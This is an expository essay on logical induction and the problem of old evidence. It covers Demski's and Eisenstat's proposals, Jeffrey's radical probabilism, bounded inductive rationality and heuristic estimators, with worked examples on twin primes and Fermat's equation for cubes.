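Demski gives two examples of methods that a trader could bet on without being able to carry them out. The more ambitious one is Solomonoff induction. No trader can run it, but Demski thinks its probabilities are well defined as long as there is a fact about whether each program eventually stops. A trader can therefore bet that these probabilities will look good in hindsight. If such bets do well, prices will shift towards predictions that Solomonoff induction would later support. Retroactive scoring would then return as a method that the market had learned to use.

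It is hard to see how anybody would settle these bets. Each k-bit program that prints the record so far adds 2^−k to the record's probability. Suppose that the programs found up to now contribute 6/1,024 to the record followed by a 1, and 2/1,024 to the record followed by a 0. The probability that the next digit is a 1 then seems to be 0.75. But suppose a 7-bit program, after running for years, prints the record followed by a 0. It contributes 8/1,024, so the probability of a 1 drops to 6/16, or 0.375. Another program might raise it again, and in general nobody can tell when the last such program has been found.

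Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can approximate Solomonoff's mixture from below. So if the probability of a whole sequence is above some level, a long enough computation will prove it. The probability of the next digit is a ratio of two such quantities, and a claim about that ratio may never be proved or refuted.

A trader can sometimes profit from sentences that never settle, but a plain bet on one such sentence remains a possible loss forever and ties up part of the trader's budget. A trader with a small budget would do better to bet on something a finite calculation can decide, such as which digit the programs of up to 100 bits will favour after running for a million steps each. It could raise these limits over time, but it would always be betting on a computable substitute for Solomonoff induction.

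One theorem directly connects logical inductors with Solomonoff induction. It concerns an endless series of yes-or-no facts that the axioms leave open. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's limiting price for any finite sequence of answers is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. If the fraction were 1/1,024, the log loss of the limiting prices would never exceed Solomonoff induction's by more than ten bits, however long the sequence. But these are the prices the inductor would reach after running forever without seeing the answers. The theorem doesn't cover an inductor that already has the answers and has just found a theory that fits them.

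Demski's other example uses a bet that can be settled. A new logical inductor has no information about what a proof is, since it handles sentences only as numbers. Suppose #92305 appears on the list of theorems. A trader bets that #92305 has a proof from the axioms, which is a separate sentence with its own price. The bet settles because somebody can find the proof and check it, and the trader wins every time because every listed theorem has a proof. Demski argues that market prices can then begin to reflect an expectation that sentences known to be provable will appear on the list, even if nobody has yet predicted a theorem this way.

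The trader's wins show that listed sentences have proofs, but the market needs the converse, that sentences with proofs will be listed. Another trader could bet that every listed sentence has fewer than a billion symbols. It would also win every time, but that would not be a reason to conclude that all sentences that short are true.

The two traders differ in how much they earn. Almost any sentence that comes up is shorter than a billion symbols, so shares in the claim that a sentence is that short cost nearly a dollar from the start and earn almost nothing. If only one sentence in ten had a proof, a share in "#92305 has a proof" might start at 10 cents and earn 90 cents. So a trader earns a lot by spotting a common feature of known facts only if the feature was unexpected. This is close to the Bayesian idea that surprising evidence counts for more.

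### The Great Master

Demski also thought Eisenstat's proposal helps explain why we value theories whose reasoning we can follow. He imagined a Great Master whose predictions always come true, but nobody else knows how he makes them. His followers can predict the world extremely well but don't understand it. Even an ideal Bayesian might come to trust him through a hypothesis that merely rules out any disagreement between his predictions and the facts, without a mechanism for their agreement.

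One problem is that only the Great Master can say what "the Great Master is always right" predicts. So Demski next supposes that the Great Master publishes his Doctrines, a long collection of rules with no unifying theme. Anyone can now apply the rules and get the same answers, much as people in the Middle Ages could have used tables of numbers copied from modern physics. But people who use the Doctrines still lack understanding, because they couldn't work out a lost one from the others.

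Demski compares understanding to knowing a proof. To understand a prediction fully, you have to be able to derive it from the theory and derive the theory from some principle, such as choosing the simplest theory consistent with all the observations. A trained neural network's predictions meet only the first condition. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the outputs, but someone who knew only the principles behind the network would train a very different one.

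Explicit methods have an advantage with old evidence because anyone can run them on it. For example, someone can give a search the first fifty years of observations of Mercury and check whether the rule it chooses predicts the next fifty. Although the observations are old, nobody knows the result until somebody does the calculation, so traders can bet on it. Nobody can run the same test on the Great Master, because he already knows what Mercury did. His followers can't calculate what he would have said if he hadn't known, so he can add to his record only by predicting new events.

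The advantage is smaller than it first appears. "Ask the Great Master for a theory" is also a procedure that people can specify in advance and check later. If his last twenty theories all predicted well, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 21/22 chance of doing so, or about 0.95, which is higher than the explicit search got. Strictly speaking, then, a trader's profits depend on a checkable record, and an explicit derivation helps mainly because it lets people build that record from data they already have. Demski concedes that his account doesn't exactly favour understanding in the sense he had defined, and he expects the best strategy to use opaque sources as well.

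### Explanation and rationalization

In a follow-up, Demski used explicit derivations to distinguish explanation from rationalization. Someone who settles on a conclusion and then looks for arguments gives us little reason to believe it, since she might have found equally good arguments for the opposite. But a teacher looking for the clearest explanation also chooses arguments for a conclusion she has already reached, as does a mathematician trying to prove a conjecture she believes on intuition. A rule that people may offer only the reasoning that originally convinced them would forbid both.

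Demski answered that some kinds of argument are much harder than others to use in support of a false conclusion. Formal proofs leave almost no room for this, arguments in physics leave some, and arguments in interior design leave plenty. When a designer tells you where to put your couch and then thinks up reasons, it's difficult to tell whether she is describing what she noticed or making it up. One reader made a similar point about computer science, where you can believe a proof even if it comes from an adversary.

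This matters for theories that people find after the facts are already known. Anyone could check Einstein's calculation for Mercury, but the calculation couldn't show whether he had tried a thousand other sets of equations first. To judge that, you need to know something about how he found the theory and how well such methods usually work.

Demski made a related point about biased advocates. If someone tries her hardest to argue for a conclusion and her case is still weak, that is evidence against the conclusion. A listener can learn from her arguments if he knows how good a case such people can usually make.

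### What the theorems support

Eisenstat's proposal has not been stated as a theorem, though several theorems about logical inductors support parts of it. Demski describes his own account of the proposal as "terribly informal", and in a later essay, *Radical Probabilism*, he called the 2018 piece speculative.

For each field n, one can quickly write down the sentence "the rule that the procedure chooses in field n will predict well" without running the procedure to find out what it chooses. So theorems about efficiently listed sentences apply to these sentences, as long as the deductive process eventually settles each one.

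One of these theorems is about calibration, the agreement between a reasoner's credences and how often she turns out to be right. Suppose the price of the sentence is between 80 and 90 cents in infinitely many fields. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the success rate in those fields settles, it settles somewhere from 80 to 90 percent. They admit that calibration alone is easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80 percent" predictions come true too rarely can label a few things she is sure of "80 percent" too.

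They therefore prove a stronger theorem about bias. It applies to any efficient way of selecting fields, such as choosing those with long records, provided there is time to work out what happened in each selected field before the market has to price the next. The average difference between the prices and the outcomes in the selected fields then goes to zero. If the procedure works in 90 percent of the fields with long records, the market can't keep pricing the procedure's choices there at 60 cents.

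When the search shows that its choice is H, this trust has to extend to H itself. That step is also sound in the long run, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices come to satisfy any linear relationship between efficiently listed sentences. For example, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the prices in each new group eventually add up to about $3, even while nobody knows which three are true. Similarly, "the procedure has chosen H, and its choice will predict well" implies "H will predict well", so the price of the second sentence must eventually be at least about as high as the price of the first.

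Other theorems concern a logical inductor's beliefs about its own future prices. In the long run, its price for each new sentence on such a list is close to the average price that it expects to give that sentence later. Suppose a search will pick one of four theories next month, each with the same chance. The reasoner expects to give the chosen theory a credence of 0.86 and each of the others 0.04. Her credence in each today should therefore be

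0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.245.

When the search finishes, her credence in one theory jumps from about 0.25 to 0.86 and her credence in each of the others falls to 0.04, although she has made no new observation. This looks much like what happened to Einstein in November 1915. She expected a large change but couldn't have known in advance which theory she would come to favor.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem called self-trust. Roughly, the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence, on the supposition that it will later give that sentence a probability above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence's current probability is low. (The exact statement uses a gradual threshold, because some sentences refer to their own future probabilities.) A reasoner with self-trust can accept the result of a search before she knows what it will be. But self-trust doesn't show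 that her later credence will be a good one. For that she has to rely on the theorems about calibration and bias, which assume an endless supply of fields to learn from, so they don't establish whether twenty are enough.

### Credit for the method

In Eisenstat's proposal, the trader backs the search procedure, and backs a theory only if the procedure chooses it. A second theory that fits all the same facts but is one symbol longer gets no backing, because the search never reaches it. A physicist asked why she accepts general relativity will mention Mercury. In Eisenstat's proposal, Mercury only explains why the search picked this theory, and the reason to trust the theory is the procedure's 18 successes in other fields. This plausibly explains why confidence rose when somebody found the theory, but it is a poor answer to the static question of why Mercury's orbit itself is evidence for general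 relativity.

The proposal also depends on earlier successes, because old evidence can support a new theory in this way only after new evidence has supported several earlier theories. In each of the 18 fields, the chosen rule had to predict observations that nobody had used to find it. Before the first success, Laplace's rule would have given the procedure a credence of 1/2, but only because it assumes that all success rates are equally likely. A logical inductor instead starts with whatever weight the trader gets from its place on the list.

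Finally, somebody has to specify the procedure before it produces the theory. "Look for a simple theory that explains the anomalies" is too vague to bet on, because people would disagree afterwards about whether a theory counted. A physicist in 1915 might well have felt that theories usually hold up if they yield a previously unexplained number without adjustment. To turn that feeling into a credence of 0.86, she would have needed a list of earlier cases and a rule for deciding which ones belonged on it.

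## Later accounts of how logical learning works (2020 to 2026)

Eisenstat's proposal attributes a rise in confidence to a method's past successes, so it needs a list of earlier cases. Two later lines of work need no such list. One starts from an idea of Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who had also tried to show why learning an implication should raise credence in a theory. He held that a rational person may change her mind without having learned any proposition that accounts for the change. The other, which began in 2022, aims by contrast at a method of estimation that revises its answer only when somebody supplies an argument, so that every revision can be traced to an argument.

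### A piece of cloth in poor light

Conditionalization applies when a reasoner becomes certain of something, and Jeffrey thought this seldom happens. Suppose someone glances at a piece of cloth in poor light, and her credence that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It is hard to name anything she is now certain of that would explain a credence of 0.8. She doesn't know in detail what light reached her eye. She may be certain that she had some experience or other, but that doesn't favour red.

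Jeffrey's rule, often called Jeffrey conditioning, adjusts her other credences to fit the new one. Let R be "the cloth is red" and S "the cloth came from the shop next door". If her credence in S is 0.9 given that the cloth is red and 0.2 given that it isn't, then

new P(S) = P(S|R) × new P(R) + P(S|not-R) × new P(not-R) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Before the glance, her credence in S was 0.55. If she had become certain that the cloth was red, it would have risen to 0.9, as ordinary conditionalization requires.

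The rule keeps the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.2 fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who thinks the matter over and decides that 0.9 was a mistake. Jeffrey also allowed for that in the position he called radical probabilism, which requires a reasoner's credences to be coherent on any given day but lets her change them from one day to the next without following his rule or any other.

### What the bookmaker has to know

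This seems to conflict with a well-known argument for conditionalization, a Dutch book that takes place over two days. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.6 in H given E. A bookmaker knows that if the reasoner learns E, she will move to credence 0.8 in H.

1. Today he buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if H is true. They agree to cancel the sale if E turns out false.
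2. He also bets her 10 cents, at even odds, that E is false.
3. If E turns out true, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents. He makes 20 cents on the ticket and loses 10 on the other bet. If E turns out false, he wins 10 cents.

She loses 10 cents either way. But the bookmaker has to know whether she will end up above or below 0.6. If she is as likely to end up at 0.4 as at 0.8, he is as likely to lose 20 cents on the ticket as to make 20. The argument therefore rules out a plan to violate conditionalization, but not an unplanned change of mind. Someone who says that she wouldn't know what to think if she saw a certain proof has no plan for a bookmaker to exploit.

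In a 2020 talk, Demski called radical probabilism "more or less the same insight" as the one he had drawn from logical induction. He was impressed that Jeffrey had reached it without worrying about unproved theorems, because Demski's main reason for allowing unplanned changes in belief is that people can reach better conclusions by thinking longer. A logical inductor differs somewhat from Jeffrey's reasoner, since its credences become coherent only in the limit.

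### Limits on changing one's mind

Radical probabilism still restricts how a reasoner's credences may change over time. Her credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. If she thinks her credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, it should be 0.6 today. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she could raise her credence now. Logical inductors obey a version of this condition in the long run.

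Her credences should also settle eventually, which conditionalization doesn't guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever she has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, her credences return to 0.5, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3. With a fair coin this happens over and over, so they never settle. A trader could buy shares in one hypothesis whenever its price fell to 1/3 and sell them when it rose to 2/3.

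A Bayesian might reply that she should have considered a fair coin as well. Demski answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, which would keep shifting the beliefs of anyone who treats the tosses as independent. She could add a hypothesis for this coin too, and he isn't sure who would win if he kept offering counterexamples and she kept adding hypotheses. The betting argument is also weaker than a classical Dutch book, because the trader may be left holding a share that never recovers its price. The logical induction criterion still counts the strategy as exploitation.

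None of these conditions separates good thinking from other causes of a change in belief. Demski says that a radical probabilist would trust the result of her own further thought but not the beliefs that a mind-altering pill would give her. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it didn't. Another reader complained that the theory leaves most of epistemology to the reasoner. A fair bookmaker may not use information that the reasoner lacks, but the theory covers only what she happened to believe, not what she ought to have known.

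### Mercury without a new proposition

Glymour's argument that old evidence is powerless depends on conditionalization. A radical probabilist can accept the argument and still say that Einstein was right to become more confident when he finished his calculation in November 1915. The radical probabilist doesn't need to find a proposition, such as Garber's "H implies E", on which Einstein conditionalized. Einstein also didn't need to have decided in advance how much each possible result should change his confidence.

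This makes the change permissible, but it doesn't explain why his confidence should have gone up. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in a theory and credence 0.2 that a calculation will give the right figure for Mercury. She might expect to move to 0.7 in the theory if it does and to 0.075 if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.2, which matches her current credence, as radical probabilism requires. But she could also expect to fall to 0.1 if the calculation succeeds and rise to 0.225 if it fails, which also averages 0.2. Like Garber's construction, radical probabilism allows both responses. A logical inductor would eventually learn which response does better, provided it met enough similar cases.

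One can always describe such a change as if it came from evidence. Moving from 0.2 to 0.7 changes the odds on the theory from 1:4 to 7:3, as a Bayesian would after seeing something about 9.3 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl used "virtual evidence" of this kind to combine the opinions of experts who can't say exactly what they have observed. The ratio is informative when an expert supplies it, but in a logical inductor it has to come from the change in price, so it can't explain that change. Demski acknowledges this, and says that the inductor actually calculates by searching for prices at which the traders' orders balance.

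### From credences to choices

Suppose someone offers you either 60 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is a 1. Under standard decision theory, you should work out the digit, which nobody can do. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) hold that a sensible person takes the 60 cents, and they look for a standard of rationality that supports this choice.

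Oesterheld and colleagues say that using a logical inductor's probabilities to work out which option has the higher expected reward fails, because it requires judgments about what the rejected option would have paid. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays a dollar if your own decision procedure picks the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If you know you will take the 50 cents, the other option looks better, but it would pay nothing if you chose it. Their theory therefore uses only the rewards that an agent actually receives.

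The agent makes a long series of choices, and before each one it estimates its reward. It compares itself with a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory has two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and those tests must show the hypothesis falling further and further short of its promises.

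Suppose that every day the agent can bet on a new, distant binary digit of pi or take a sure payment, which is 60 cents on odd days and 30 cents on even days. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent always receives that amount when it follows the recommendation, so it can't go on estimating less. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, betting earns more than that on average in the long run, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 49 cents either. Similar hypotheses promise amounts ever closer to 50 cents, so the agent's estimates must approach at least 60 cents on odd days and 50 on even days. Since it may not overestimate, it must earn 55 cents a day on average, which requires taking the sure payment on almost all odd days and betting on the digit on almost all even days.

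Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before each choice. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 90 cents from the digit loses 40 cents on average each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up without limit over time, so the agent never stops testing any hypothesis that keeps outbidding the agent's estimates. But the total paid to all hypotheses each round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less to these tests on average.

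A decision made by auction is easier to trace than a price in a logical inductor, because a single hypothesis wins each auction and one can look up its promise and its record. But the promise and record don't explain why its advice is good. A hypothesis also gets no credit for old evidence, because the auction changes its wealth only when it wins and the agent follows its advice.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticized the theory of logical inductors for setting no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and giving no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent of their kind needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but only slightly more. They don't say how many choices the agent needs to make before it does well, and they think no theory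 could tell us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. They also leave open whether they can strengthen their standard to yield the coherence that logical inductors achieve.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Mathematicians often estimate quantities that they can't calculate, and they can usually explain how. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose to make this reasoning precise with a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on those arguments. It wouldn't look for arguments itself, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs.

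Its main principle would be the presumption of independence, which the mathematician Terence Tao had already described. If you know of no connection between A and B, you multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both are true. You revise the result if you later notice a connection.

We can estimate how many of the 10,000 whole numbers just above a million are the smaller member of a pair of twin primes, x and x + 2. About one number in 13.8 is prime in this region. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 times, which gives 52 pairs. But if x is prime, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. An arbitrary number has a two in three chance of not being a multiple of 3, but x + 2 has only a one in two chance, because a large prime x leaves a remainder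 of 1 or 2 about equally often, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. Divisibility by larger primes has similar but smaller effects.

| Argument supplied | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| One number in 13.8 is prime | 52 |
| x + 2 is odd if x is an odd prime | 105 |
| x + 2 is more often a multiple of 3 | 79 |
| x + 2 is more often a multiple of 5 | 74 |
| The same for every larger prime | 69 |

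Christiano and colleagues report that all the known corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30 percent. The table shows why the estimate moved from 105 to 79.

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as we include larger numbers, so the method gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. If we had asked about x and x + 1 instead, the first step would also have given 52 pairs near a million and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. Then we would notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and both estimates would drop to 0. A Bayesian who conditionalizes can never lower a credence of 1. Christiano and colleagues accept such reversals because their probabilities cover only the chance that primes are distributed in an unusual way, not the chance that someone will notice a connection they missed.

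### What an estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have. It should estimate constants correctly, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates. Its estimates should never contradict a proof it has received. They also shouldn't depend on irrelevant arguments, the order in which arguments arrive, or how often an argument is repeated. The estimator should presume independence unless it has been given an argument for a connection. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator with all six properties, and their best attempt often produces probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

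Demski's troll could still influence such an estimator by choosing which arguments to supply, though not by rearranging them. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A is actually +1 and the others are −1, so the sum is −1. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1, which is further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues conclude that even an ideal estimator's estimates would sometimes become less accurate after a valid argument.

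They also want to exclude estimates obtained by random sampling. Suppose a program outputs 1 on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. This is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, stronger than a heuristic argument, which may have overlooked something. But the sample doesn't show why the program behaves this way. An argument from the program's structure would show which features matter, and so how one could alter the program without changing its behaviour. They call reasoning from samples inductive and reasoning from structure deductive, though they admit they can't define the difference.

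By this standard, logical induction is inductive. Christiano and colleagues say that it would not automatically revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on noticing the argument above, but would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them make good predictions. They add that mathematicians also trust heuristic arguments partly because such arguments have worked before. But describing how someone comes to trust a kind of argument doesn't describe the argument itself. Neyman continued the project in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) under the name of deductive estimation. He wanted one framework that could handle a very large class of arguments, rather than a separate method for each problem.

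### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should count each as 4.5, for a total of 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

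Before it receives the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90. Radical probabilism puts the same condition on a reasoner's future credences. A related condition is that the estimator's estimate of one quantity shouldn't help predict its error about another. If it did, the estimator could have used the first estimate to improve the second.

A program could cheat on the first condition by recognising any question about its own later estimates and repeating its current one. The paper therefore tries a different test, which requires an estimator's errors to average out to zero over a whole collection of similar problems. But for one kind of problem, about products of random quantities, even the simplest type of accurate estimator is at least as hard to compute as a large family of counting problems with no known efficient method. For the permanent of a matrix, which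 is a sum of products of its entries, the paper finds an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returns a negative answer when every entry is positive and the permanent must therefore be positive. The paper concludes that averaging over problems is unlikely to give the right definition.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a great deal about their algorithm, but it is very hard to say why the algorithm changed a particular price. A heuristic estimator would provide an explanation with every revision, but in 2024 such a program was still hypothetical.

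### Fermat's equation for cubes

Christiano and colleagues give an example from mathematics that closely resembles the problem of old evidence. They consider whether any positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. If cubes were scattered independently, we would expect about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and the expected number would keep growing, very slowly, without limit. The presumption of independence therefore gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. A search up to a million finds none, which had only about a 5 percent chance of happening. This suggests that something may be wrong, but infinitely many numbers remain, so the estimate is still 1.

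Then someone notices a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Solutions for different numbers therefore aren't independent. More careful work shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. The failed search was old evidence, and it became decisive when someone found the link between small and large solutions.

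A heuristic estimator would treat the search and the link as two arguments, and it would reach 0 whichever came first. Radical probabilism allows a large fall in credence here but doesn't require one. In a logical inductor, the price of "there is a solution" may fall before a refutation arrives if some traders have learned to profit from links of this kind, but it would be hard to tell from the record of their trades that the formula was the reason.

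Einstein's case is harder for an estimator because "general relativity is true" isn't a mathematical claim. But what the theory's equations imply about Mercury is a mathematical question, and his calculation helped answer it. A working estimator could supply the probability that each theory gives to the known facts, which retroactive scoring needs, and revise it as the calculations progressed. It would also provisionally estimate this probability for rival theories that nobody had yet worked through, so a scientist could compare them with the theory she had worked through. She would still have to choose the theories' prior probabilities.
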